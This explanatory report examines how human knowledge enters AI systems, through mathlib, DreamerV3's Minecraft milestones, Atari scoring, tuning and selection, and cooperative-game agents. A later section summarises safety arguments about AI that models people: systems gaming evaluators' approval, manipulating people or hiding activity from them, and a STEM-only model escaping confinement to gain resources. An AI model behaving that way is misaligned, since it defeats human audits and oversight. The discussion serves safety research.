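Contributors have to choose between logically equivalent definitions. Gusakov (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, describes how they test a candidate by proving standard theorems with it, and discard it if it is awkward to use. They also consider how general and readable it is, and how well it works with Lean's type system. According to *Categorical Foundations of Formalized Condensed Mathematics* (2024), mathlib usually has one "official" definition of each concept, with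 related results built around it.

People who build a library must also decide how general to make each theorem. A theorem about whole numbers may also hold for fractions, or for anything that can be added and multiplied. *What is the point of computers?* (2021) lists working "in the correct generality" among mathlib's principles. A more general theorem covers more cases but can be harder to apply, and the right level is usually hard to find at first.

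People also decide which steps of a proof to name. Mathematicians rely on many small facts that nobody has written down formally, and *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes a program that looks for these missing facts. Whether a missing fact counts as a gap depends on how mathematicians work, because a logician could derive any of these facts when needed.

Finally, contributors mark some theorems for automatic use. The tactic `simp` simplifies an expression by repeatedly replacing the left side of a marked equation with the right side. For example, it can use x + 0 = x to remove a zero. The equation is equally true in reverse, but a program that replaced x with x + 0 would add zeros forever. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) explains that the library also has to write expressions in a standard form, because `simp` matches how a formula is written and not only what it means.

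*The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) counts 40,223 entries marked `simp`, or 17.1% of the total. AlphaProof's reward is −1 for each use of `simp`, whether the tactic applies one marked theorem or fifty, so what counts as a short proof depends partly on which entries people have marked.

Mathlib has also become a standard for judging machine-written mathematics. *Lean Census* (2026) compares other Lean libraries, including AI-generated ones, with mathlib on measures such as how often they reuse lemmas. It expresses the difference as a distance, where 1 means that a library differs from mathlib as much as a typical area of mathlib differs from the rest. This comparison can show that a library's style is unusual, but not that it is worse.

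### One fact with and without a definition

A definition can save work in a proof, as an example with even numbers shows. Mathlib defines a number as even if it equals r + r for some r, and it includes a lemma that the sum of two even numbers is even. To prove that a + b + c + d is even when all four numbers are, we can apply this lemma first to a + b, then to a + b + c, and then to the whole sum.

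Without the definition, even the statement is longer: "if a = p + p, b = q + q, c = r + r and d = s + s, then there is a number t with a + b + c + d = t + t". The proof first replaces a, b, c and d, which takes four steps. It then has to combine the pairs. Combining two of them takes four steps, which use only the rules for reordering and regrouping a sum:

(x + x) + (y + y)
= x + (x + (y + y))
= x + ((x + y) + y)
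= x + (y + (x + y))
= (x + y) + (x + y)

The proof does this three times and ends by naming t = p + q + r + s, for a total of 4 + 12 + 1 = 17 steps instead of 3. Proving the lemma takes 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 steps, so the library saves work even if we use the lemma only for this theorem. In Minimo's arithmetic the long version would be far longer, because the reordering and regrouping rules are theorems that the agent would have to prove again for each use.

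The reductions in proof length multiply when lemmas build on other lemmas. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) calculated how long each entry in mathlib would be if every reference were expanded into Lean's basic terms. The expanded length roughly doubled with each additional layer of definitions and theorems, while the entries as written in mathlib hardly got longer. One theorem about integrals takes up 9 tokens in mathlib but about 2 × 10⁵⁴ terms when expanded, so no search could find such a proof without the intermediate steps.

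### How much do extra lemmas help?

Researchers have tried to measure the value of lemmas by adding new ones to existing libraries. Kaliszyk and Urban (2013), in *Lemma Mining over HOL Light*, searched human proofs for useful intermediate results that nobody had named, and made thousands of them available to automatic provers. *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas* (2014) gives about 5% as its most cautious estimate of the improvement. It also reports a 21.4% gain on a larger collection of theorems, but other changes to the method contributed to it.

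A few well-chosen lemmas can be useful in many proofs. *REFACTOR* (2024) describes a neural network that learned to extract reusable theorems from human proofs. With 16 new theorems, the researchers could rewrite the proofs of 14,092 of the 27,220 theorems in the Metamath library.

New tactics can help too. *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* (2025) presents a program that finds repeated patterns in proofs and turns them into tactics. The new tactics made proofs 26% shorter and, on a set of 50 proofs, let an existing prover prove 2.7 times as many theorems. The second result is preliminary because the set is so small.

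All of these experiments added to a library that people had already organised well, so they probably understate what the original lemmas contribute. A more informative test would remove the human lemmas and let a prover rebuild them. Bansal and colleagues could have done this with the HOL Light library, but they removed only the proofs.

### Is mathematics independent of people?

Poesia and colleagues present Minimo as an exploration of the Platonic view that mathematics can be discovered from its axioms. The proof checker supports this view to some extent, because whether a statement follows from given axioms does not depend on who is asking. Minimo also proved some textbook theorems it had never seen. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers picked short theorems that used the same few symbols as the axioms, and any agent that got better at such proofs would probably prove some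 of them.

Aksenov and colleagues argue that the mathematics people value is a tiny part of all valid mathematics, distinguished by how well definitions and lemmas can shorten it. They suggest that mathematics that can be shortened this way suits human minds, which can remember only a limited number of concepts. If they are right, the way mathlib divides mathematics into concepts reflects a limit of human memory.

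But a machine with limited memory and computing time would need shortcuts too, so the pattern may not be specific to people. Aksenov and colleagues had no non-human mathematics to compare with mathlib, and instead compared it with simple mathematical models of strings of symbols. They acknowledge that Lean's design and the contributors' choices partly shape the library.

They propose using this kind of compression to measure how interesting a piece of mathematics is, which could guide an AI system without asking people what they like. This measure might have steered Minimo away from its long conjecture about e. It is an open question whether it would lead to mathematics that people recognise as deep. Hubert and colleagues also describe giving AI a sense of mathematical taste or beauty as an open question.

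Most of the human influence therefore enters through the choice of questions, even though the answers do not depend on people. A prover trained on mathlib's theorems inherits a record of which ideas people found useful, but this record contains little information about what they believe or want. The text used to train AlphaProof before any Lean could contain more, because people wrote it to explain things to other people.

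## Atari and Minecraft: benchmarks, tuning and the choice of what to publish

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem prover has succeeded, but a video game score means little until researchers compare it with the scores of people and other programs. They also choose the games, adjust the agent's settings and decide which results to publish, and each of these choices can bring in human knowledge.

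*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, a Google DeepMind agent that learned more than 150 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots and playing the building game *Minecraft*. The paper reports that DreamerV3 was the first program to find diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch "without human data or curricula".

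### How DreamerV3 learns

DreamerV3 trains three neural networks at once. The *world model* turns each observation into a compact code and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue. The *critic* estimates the return, and the *actor* chooses actions. The actor and critic learn mostly from sequences of about 15 steps that the world model generates, so they need less experience of the real game. When the agent plays, the actor picks each action without a tree search.

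DreamerV3's world model also has to reconstruct the observation from its code, unlike MuZero's model, which learns only from rewards, values and search results. The agent can therefore learn how a game works even while it scores no points. In tests on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on this reconstruction.

Rewards differ greatly in size between tasks, which normally forces researchers to adjust an agent's settings for each one. DreamerV3 instead compresses large numbers with the function

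symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1).

This turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8, so the same network can learn from games with very different scores.

### What people supplied in Minecraft

A player needs a series of tools to get a diamond. A wooden pickaxe can break stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and only an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get one. The game generates a new world for every episode.

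The table combines details from the 2025 paper, its preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), and PyPI's *Minecraft Diamond Env*, the download page for the environment:

| What people supplied | Details | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone rewards | 1 for the first of each of these 12 items in an episode: three pickaxes (wooden, stone and iron), four other wooden items (log, plank, stick and crafting table), cobblestone, a furnace, iron ore, an iron ingot and a diamond | Reward |
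| Health reward | 0.01 for each health point regained, −0.01 for each one lost | Reward |
| Observations | A 64 × 64 image; items held now and the most held so far; the item in hand; health, hunger and breath | Representation |
| Movement and digging | Do nothing; attack; turn up, down, left or right; move forward, back, left or right; jump; place dirt | Representation |
| Making and using items | Craft planks, a stick, a crafting table, a furnace or any of three pickaxes; place a crafting table or furnace; equip any of the pickaxes; smelt iron | Representation |
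| Changes to the controls | Blocks break faster; one jump command holds the key for 200 milliseconds | Rules |
| End of an episode | Death, or 36,000 steps (30 minutes) | Rules |

The 25 actions contain a lot of knowledge about the task. Minecraft has over 350 crafting recipes, but the agent can use only seven of them, plus smelting, and all of these are steps toward getting a diamond. It never has to find out which items are worth making. The agent also crafts an item with a single action, whereas a person has to open a menu and arrange the ingredients.

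Hafner and colleagues sped up block breaking, as earlier researchers had, because an agent that samples its actions from a probability distribution is unlikely to hold a button down for hundreds of steps. DreamerV3's own design adds to this problem, so the change to the game partly compensates for a choice made in designing the agent. To keep the agent exploring, DreamerV3 always spreads 1% of the probability evenly over all 25 actions, which limits the probability of "attack" to 0.9904. Even an agent that had learned to keep attacking would do so for 200 steps in a row only about 15% of the time (0.9904²⁰⁰).

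The team also had people play, and fixed the faults they found. For example, the original environment ended the episode when the agent broke diamond ore, often before it could pick up the diamond and receive the reward.

All ten trained agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, but by the end of training they found one in only 0.4% of episodes.

### Are the milestones a curriculum?

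The claim that DreamerV3 had no curriculum is correct in the narrow sense that its task and rewards stayed the same throughout. An adaptive curriculum would have changed what the agent practised as it improved.

But the milestones act much like a curriculum. They divide a long task into short steps, and since each tool requires earlier items, the agent meets these steps in roughly the order a teacher would choose. Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* explains that the intermediate rewards prompted the agent to choose actions more likely to lead to a diamond. Someone who knew the game had to write the list of milestones, so it is more accurate to describe the agent as learning from a fixed set of human-written subgoals.

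The subgoals were not enough by themselves. In the preprint, three other learning algorithms, IMPALA, Rainbow and PPO, had average returns of 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1 and never found a diamond. DreamerV3 averaged 9.1, so its learning method made a difference. The team did not report training the same agent with a reward only for the diamond, which would have measured how much the subgoals contributed.

Dreamer 4, a later agent from the same line of research, learned from recorded play instead of using data-free training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that it obtained diamonds without practising in the game.

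### Scoring Atari games against people

Points in different Atari games are not comparable, so researchers usually convert them to a *human-normalised score*:

100% × (agent − random)/(human − random)

Here "random" is the score of a program that picks actions at random, and "human" is the score of a human tester. In the game *Alien*, these are 228 and 7,128 points, and DreamerV3 scored 10,977. Its normalised score is therefore

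100% × (10,977 − 228)/(7,128 − 228) ≈ 156%.

The human record in *Alien* is 251,916. If we use that record as the human baseline instead of the tester's score, DreamerV3 gets only 4%. Whether the agent looks better than people or far worse in this game depends on which human score we choose.

The method of averaging also affects the scores. Over 57 games, DreamerV3 had a median of 830% and a mean of 3,381% on the tester's scale. Its mean was 74% of the human records, but this fell to 38% when Hafner and colleagues capped each game at 100%, because very high scores in a few games had raised the average. The tester averaged 13% of the records.

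These agents also practised far longer than a person would. In a separate test on 26 games, DreamerV3 had only 400,000 frames per game, or about two hours of play. Its mean score was 125% and its median was 49%, so whether it beat the tester depends on which average is used. Canaan and colleagues argue that no comparison between people and programs in a game can be completely fair.

Agents don't learn directly from the score of the one human tester, but that score affects which designs researchers prefer. The tester beat random play by 28 points in *Breakout* and by 6,900 in *Alien*, so a new design that gains 28 points in *Breakout* raises the mean human-normalized score as much as one that gains 6,900 in *Alien*.

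### What people know before they start playing

People learn most video games much faster than agents do, partly because they recognise what is on the screen. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured this by removing familiar cues from a game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door. The rules and the shortest route to the door stayed the same. A different group of 120 people played each version:

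| What players saw | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Objects hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder in a different texture | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
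| All of these cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

The general expectation that distinct objects are worth exploring mattered more than knowing what a particular object was. In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but when plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players did.

Dubey and colleagues then tested a reinforcement-learning agent with an extra reward for exploring. They used smaller games because the full game was too hard for it. In one small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the agent needed about 4 million. New textures that hid the usual cues more than doubled the number of key presses people needed but made little difference to the agent.

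In further tests, the agent did about as well without recognisable objects, distinct objects or visible differences between platforms and empty space. It did worse only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, needing almost twice as many steps. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats similar patterns alike wherever they appear. The architecture gave the agent one human assumption about images, but no knowledge of what keys, ladders or enemies usually do. These figures are averages over five successful runs, so they do not show whether some versions made failure more likely.

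The milestone rewards in Minecraft partly replace the everyday knowledge that the agent lacks. A person can guess that a pickaxe is for digging, while DreamerV3 received a reward for making one.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, players went straight to a princess and missed rewards hidden elsewhere, while an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

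### Selection as a channel

After trying many designs, researchers usually publish only those that score well. Even if every run is data-free, the published agent depends on which designs people tested and which results they preferred.

DeepMind automated part of this selection for AlphaGo. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, describe how the company tuned between 3 and 10 settings at a time, such as how much the search explored. Earlier, the team had tested one setting at a time, with 1,000 games for each value. Trying five values for each of six settings would have taken more than eight days on 400 graphics processors. The new method worked as follows:

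1. Play 50 games between a version with new settings and a fixed version.
2. Fit a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the win rate of untested settings from the results of similar ones, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.
3. Test the settings with the largest expected improvement, and repeat.
4. Keep the settings with the best estimated win rate.

In two rounds of development before the match with Lee Sedol, tuning AlphaGo's search raised its win rate against the untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in one round and 64.4% in the other, gains of 94 and 103 Elo points. With a tuned formula for dividing up its thinking time, AlphaGo won 66.5% of games against a version that used a fixed 30 seconds per move. Tuning the fast versions of AlphaGo that generated training data added 129 to 300 Elo points. Chen and colleagues found that the best settings were often far from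 those chosen by hand, and that some worked well only in combination.

The tuning also influenced later designs. It gave increasing weight to the neural network's estimates of a position and less to *roll-outs*, quick simulated games played to the end. DeepMind eventually dropped roll-outs, and AlphaGo Zero never used them.

Silver and colleagues also used Gaussian process optimisation to choose AlphaGo Zero's search settings. They tuned the settings first with a network from a preliminary run, then again for the 40-day run with the network from the three-day run. They scored the settings through games between versions of the program, so the tuning used no human games. Plaat notes that AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's settings. Since AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi, the settings cannot have mainly encoded knowledge about Go.

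### Luck and unreported failures

Choosing the version with the best score can reward luck as well as good design. If a program wins half of its games in the long run, its result over 50 games typically varies by about 7 percentage points, so the best of 20 equally good versions would appear to win about 63%. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by combining the results of similar settings instead of relying on a single result.

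Training results also depend on luck, because each run starts from a *random seed*, a number that determines the network's initial parameters and other random choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), by Henderson and colleagues, examined how seeds, settings and code differences change the results of well-known algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes its most surprising finding, which was that when ten runs of one algorithm with the same settings were split into two groups of five, the results could look as if they came from two different algorithms. All the papers that Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

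Henderson and colleagues recommended running many seeds and reporting every setting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". Hafner and colleagues used ten seeds for Minecraft, and all ten agents found a diamond, so that result is unlikely to be luck. They used five seeds for most of their other benchmarks.

Readers can't tell whether a success was luck if researchers don't report their failures. Marcus compares this to the *file-drawer problem* in psychology and medicine, where unsuccessful studies often go unpublished. He recommends that machine-learning researchers register their experiments in advance and report negative results systematically. His suspicion that DeepMind hid a failed attempt at Go remains unsupported, but his general concern is sound.

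Unreported failures also make a system look less dependent on human knowledge than it is. Suppose a team tries ten encodings of a game and the agent learns with only one. If the team reports only that one, readers may assume almost any encoding would have worked. Pollack and Blair, by contrast, reported in their work on backgammon that only one of ten repeats of their original experiment produced a competitive player.

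### How much information selection can pass

Choosing the best of 1,024 runs passes on at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one run. A team that made 100 such choices would pass on at most 1,000 bits. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero's three-day run included 4.9 million games, and each result provided at most 1 bit.

Selection cannot build detailed knowledge into a system that lacks it. If a trait appears in a fraction p of all runs, the chance that the best of N runs has it is at most N × p. If one run in a million has the trait, choosing from 1,024 runs raises the chance to at most about 0.1%. But if one run in a thousand has it, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 1,024 does, and a test that favours the trait would then pick such a run.

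The 10-bit limit applies only to choosing among existing runs. Someone who rewrites the reward or the code after seeing the results can add much more information. For example, picking the 11 intermediate milestones from Minecraft's roughly 400 items takes about 70 bits. A small amount of information can also have a large effect, since one bit is enough to specify whether a program learns to win or to lose.

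### The outer loop

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, who have written about the risks of human models, distinguish the optimisation inside training from an outer loop in which people debug a system and run it again. They regard the outer loop as weaker optimisation. This is plausible when people do the work by hand, because training can make millions of small adjustments while a person examines a few versions.

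DreamerV3 supports this view, since the team used its default settings for Minecraft and did not need to tune them again. Hafner said of Minecraft in Scientific American, "We built this whole algorithm without that in mind". The settings therefore contained little or no knowledge specific to Minecraft, although the rewards and actions did contain such knowledge.

Hafner and colleagues did, however, choose the amount of training per step of experience separately for each benchmark, from 32 in Minecraft to 1,024 in a set of small diagnostic tasks. They also revised the shared settings between versions of the preprint. The part of the training formula that teaches the world model to predict the next code had a weight of 0.5 in the first version, which they later raised to 1. They tried alternatives for several other parts and rejected those that worked less well across their benchmarks. People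 still tuned the method by trial and error, but for a whole collection of tasks instead of each task separately.

Newer systems automate the loop. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that DiscoRL, a 2025 system that learned its own rule for updating agents, can match or surpass human-designed rules on Atari and two other benchmarks. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), the search for DiscoRL's Atari-trained rule took about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion across 57 games. *GREMLIN* follows the same procedure on a smaller scale. It trains 32 agents at a time, calculates how changes to the rule would affect their performance, and adjusts the rule accordingly. Each adjustment can change many numbers at once, so the limit of 10 bits per choice does not apply. This outer loop is much closer in strength to ordinary training than human debugging is.

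Other systems use language models to write the learning code, which brings in knowledge from human text. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) changes several parts of a working program. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for entirely new update rules. The researchers banned standard methods to encourage unusual ones, and the resulting algorithms were competitive after their settings were tuned further.

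Tests can influence an automated loop even when researchers try to keep them separate. *DiscoGen* (2026) includes instructions that an automated system wrote for a language model. The model has to improve agents on *Breakout* and *Freeway* and will also face hidden test games. But the instructions give the best result so far on one of the hidden games, *Asterix*, and advice on how to repeat it, so that game had already influenced the search.

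An automated loop's objective determines what it learns about people. DiscoRL's rule came from game scores, so a stronger search mainly fitted it better to those games. Human approval can also serve as the score, as it partly did when a committee chose the final version of GT Sophy. A stronger search would then fit the system more closely to the judges' opinions, including their mistaken ones.

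## Knowledge of a task and knowledge of human minds

A system that learns what its judges approve of may learn to win their approval with bad work. Kumar and Garrabrant give this as a main reason for caution in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, which calls for more research on safe AI systems that do not model people. They worry mainly about models of how people evaluate things, such as what people approve of or what looks good to them when they have little time. These judgments can differ from what people would want after careful thought.

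### The case for avoiding human models

Suppose engineers ask an advanced AI system to design public transport for a new city. They first test it on invented city data, and the designs look good. If the system knows nothing about human judgement, this is good evidence that the designs are good. If it has a model of the people judging it, it may have found bad designs that appeal to them. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that models of humans make *independent audits* harder in this way.

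Suppose half of the possible designs are good, and the judges accept 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The probability that an accepted design is good is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. If the system's knowledge of the judges raises the acceptance of bad designs to 80%, the probability falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%, and the audit is almost worthless. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a system to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They worry less about the outer loop of debugging, although it can also favour designs that fool people.

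The argument is strongest when human judgement is the only test. Knowledge of people does not help a system get a false proof past a proof checker.

Models of humans could also make programming errors more dangerous. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a puzzle-solving system will fail at puzzles, but a system with a detailed model of human preferences might pursue whatever people most dislike. A good psychological model would also make it easier for a system to manipulate people, hide activity from them or predict which security holes they will overlook. If a system pursues human values, outsiders could influence it by threatening those values. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

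They concede that avoiding human models completely is difficult. A transport system is for people, so its specification has to describe them to some extent. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. But they expect a system trained in a procedurally generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

In a 2021 conversation with the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah, Garrabrant gave a further reason, which he had come to consider the strongest. People who inspect a system's internal workings may be able to tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people, but they would find it much harder to tell whether it is modeling people for a legitimate purpose or to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

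### What avoiding them would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is unclear how to use a system without human models to bring about a good future, even if it is superb at proving theorems. Shah argues that a system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and that each bit of information about what people want halves that number. The most useful systems will have many such bits and will therefore understand people well. Shah also thinks that learning reasoning from people is much easier than discovering it through something like evolution, so developers who avoid human models would probably fall behind their competitors.

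Human oversight creates another difficulty, because when people judge how a system reasons, their feedback contains information about their own standards, which the system is likely to learn. Feedback on results alone can be almost independent of people, as when a proof checker accepts a proof. Garrabrant raised this point, and Shah restated it as a distinction between feedback on results and feedback on process. Shah guessed that feedback on process might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a number he said he had made up. In a sales or marketing system it might add only 1%, because such a system has to know about people anyway.

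Shah still favours this kind of oversight because he thinks it could make systems much safer. A developer who keeps out human models therefore gives up one of the main ways to correct bad reasoning.

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, has described a proposal called *STEM AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it reasons about nothing else. Such a model might help to cure major diseases but have too little information about people to deceive them well.

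Hubinger sees several problems with this. The model would probably be dangerous if it started to consider the outside world, so its safety depends on keeping its thinking confined. A model that stays within its field could still create another model that does not. STEM AI could not help align other AI systems with human aims, because this requires thinking about people. It might therefore speed up powerful technology without making it safer. Shah adds that a far more intelligent system with its own goals would have a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, to gain resources.

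Current systems don't meet Hubinger's condition merely by working on mathematics. AlphaProof's network learned from human text before it tried to prove anything. Minimo used no text and comes much closer to meeting it, but could prove only fairly simple theorems.

### Three grades of human knowledge

It helps to separate three grades of human knowledge:

| Grade | What it concerns | Examples |
|---|---|---|
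| Task knowledge | A subject that people happen to understand | How to capture stones in Go; how friction works |
| Traces of people | Effects of human bodies, tastes or decisions on a task | The 19 × 19 board; a robot hand with five fingers |
| Human model | How people think, choose or judge | Which move a person will play; what a steward will consider unfair |

Task knowledge reveals something about people only if it reflects a choice they made. The usual values of the chess pieces do not reflect such a choice, because AlphaZero arrived at similar values from the rules. People did choose which theorems to include in mathlib, since infinitely many others are equally true. But a learner can detect that choice only if it has information about the alternatives. A prover with access only to mathlib would have nothing to compare it with, whereas one that compared it with randomly generated theorems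 might find that the library is unusually well organised.

To infer a model of people from a trace, a learner also needs information about how people's actions could have produced the trace and an assumption about how people choose. OpenAI's robot controller could learn that the Rubik's cube fits the robot's hand. To infer that the cube's makers had similar hands, it would need the information that the cube had makers and that they build toys to fit their own bodies. Its simulator contained no makers, and its reward did not depend on inferring anything about them.

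Other traces are more informative. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a robot that finds a spotless carpet in a room people have been using. If the robot knows that shoes leave marks and that people would otherwise have walked on the carpet, it can infer that they avoided it on purpose and that it should do the same. The size of a Go board supports no such inference, since patience, tradition or chance could all explain it.

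### Inferring preferences from a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm. In its main example, Alice has been moving around a room that contains a fragile vase. She tells a robot to go to a door but forgets to mention the vase. The robot's only information is that the vase is still intact.

The algorithm considers different reward functions that Alice might have. For each one, θ, it calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room in its present state, s₀:

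p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

The sum covers every possible history that ends in s₀. The algorithm then searches for the reward function that makes this probability highest and combines that function with the robot's instructions.

The formula requires a rule for how Alice acts. The researchers assumed that she chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward she can expect after taking it. She therefore usually picks the best action but sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake.

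Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and each time she had two equally short routes, one of which would have broken the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes the safe route half the time, and the vase has a (1/2)⁵ ≈ 3% chance of surviving all five crossings. If breaking it would lower her reward by 3 points, she takes the safe route with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 95%, and the vase has about a 78% chance of surviving. An intact vase is about 25 times as likely if she cares. If she seemed equally likely to care or not beforehand, finding the vase intact raises the probability that she cares to about 96%.

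This conclusion depends on the rule for Alice's behaviour. If she chose her routes at random whatever her preferences, a learner could infer nothing about them from the intact vase. If she tended to choose what she disliked, the same evidence would suggest that she wanted the vase broken. A learner can infer Alice's preferences from the room only if it already has a simple model of how people act. Here the programmers supplied that model, along with an exact description of how the room works, a list of features that might matter to her, and the length of time she had been acting.

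Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds. In one, a robot with no instructions found two apples in a basket that had started out empty, inferred that Alice wanted to collect apples, and gathered more. But when the vase stood far from Alice's route, the robot could learn nothing about her preferences from the vase being intact, and it broke the vase. The robot avoided this mistake when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then also considered routes on which she would have come across the vase.

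When the algorithm assumed that Alice had been acting for much longer than she had, it became worse at inferring that she wanted apples, because she could have collected far more than two in that time. It still tended to infer correctly what the robot should avoid.

In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the hand-written features and the exact description of the environment with learned components. Their algorithm could reproduce a skill in the MuJoCo simulator after observing a single state. But that state came from a policy that performed the skill optimally, so the test did not include the mistakes and half-finished jobs that people leave behind.

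AlphaZero had none of these components for interpreting the rules of chess. A more general system might learn them elsewhere, for example by watching other agents change their surroundings, and later apply them to traces that people leave.

### Counting the bits

The information in the rules of Go can be roughly compared with the information in human games. A compact statement of the rules takes about 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits at 8 bits per character, and compression could reduce this further.

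DeepMind trained the first AlphaGo to imitate human moves in about 30 million positions from an online Go server. Specifying one of 250 legal moves takes log₂ 250 ≈ 8 bits, but human moves are partly predictable, so suppose each one adds only 3 bits for someone who already predicts moves well. The 30 million moves then contain about 90 million bits, roughly 11,000 times as much information as the rules. If each move added only 1 bit and the rules took ten times as much space, the moves would still contain 375 times as much information as the rules.

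By this estimate, DeepMind removed over 99.9% of the information in these two sources when it dropped the human games. The count does not measure what the information was about. At 200 moves per game and 3 bits per move, the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's three-day run contained about 3 billion bits, over 30 times as much as the human games, but they described a program's play. The sentence "people tend to trust confident speakers" takes only about 300 bits and is already a very small human model.

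Some information about Go is also information about people. AlphaGo Zero and professionals both look for good moves, so its network contained a lot of information about human play, even though it was trained without human games. The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves somewhat better, and much of the difference probably comes from human habits.

A better measure would count only what a system knows about people beyond what follows from the task:

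I(M; H | T)

Here M is what the system has learned, H is human behaviour and T is everything true of the task. The formula measures how much information M and H still share once T is known. A listener at the conversation between Garrabrant and Shah suggested a measure of this kind, and Garrabrant thought that nobody had yet invented quite the right concept. For Go, T would have to include the best move in every position, which nobody knows.

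### Self-play agents and human partners

Cooperative games are a better test than chess or Go of whether an agent lacks a model of human behavior, because a partner's unexpected mistake hurts both players. In a two-player contest such as chess or Go, an opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps the agent.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it on a dish. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The researchers trained one kind of agent by self-play, another with a small population of other agents, and a third with a program that imitated people. They had recorded 12 to 17 usable games between people in each of five kitchens. The imitation program learned from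 some of these games, and the researchers used the rest to train a second imitation program for testing.

Sixty people then played with one kind of agent each. The agents that had trained with the imitation of people scored higher overall than both other kinds, and chance would produce a difference this large in at most about 1% of experiments. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games in which, for example, people did nothing or deliberately got in the agent's way. With these games included, the advantage over self-play was less certain, as chance would produce a difference that large in about 6% of experiments.

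The self-play agents were also poor at predicting what people would do. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The researchers suspected that people's ability to adapt hid some of the agents' faults.

They also discussed another possible explanation for their result. The imitation of people was erratic, so it may have helped simply by exposing the agent to more situations. They suggested training a single agent on many different kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating.

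Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did this with a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Their agent trained only with itself, but it scored higher with real people than agents trained with a varied population in a single kitchen. People also rated it the best partner of the agents tested. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined varied environments with varied partners and outperformed the methods they used for comparison.

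An agent can therefore learn to cooperate with people without human data, at least in a simple game. This doesn't mean it has a model of people, because general habits, such as keeping out of the way, may be enough. The new kitchens also partly reused earlier human design, because Jha and colleagues took the wall layouts from the five kitchens that Carroll's team had used.

*Diplomacy* is a harder test. Seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and all give orders to their units at the same time. They often need to support each other's moves, and a support order works only if it matches the move exactly. In the *no-press* version, players cannot communicate, so they must guess what the others will do.

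Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. In a two-player version, it beat top human players with an average score of 78% over 26 games, after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the researchers tested single agents against six copies of another. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games, and the human-initialised agent started from human games and improved through self-play. An agent of equal strength should score 1/7, or about 14.3%:

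| Single agent | Six opponents | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |

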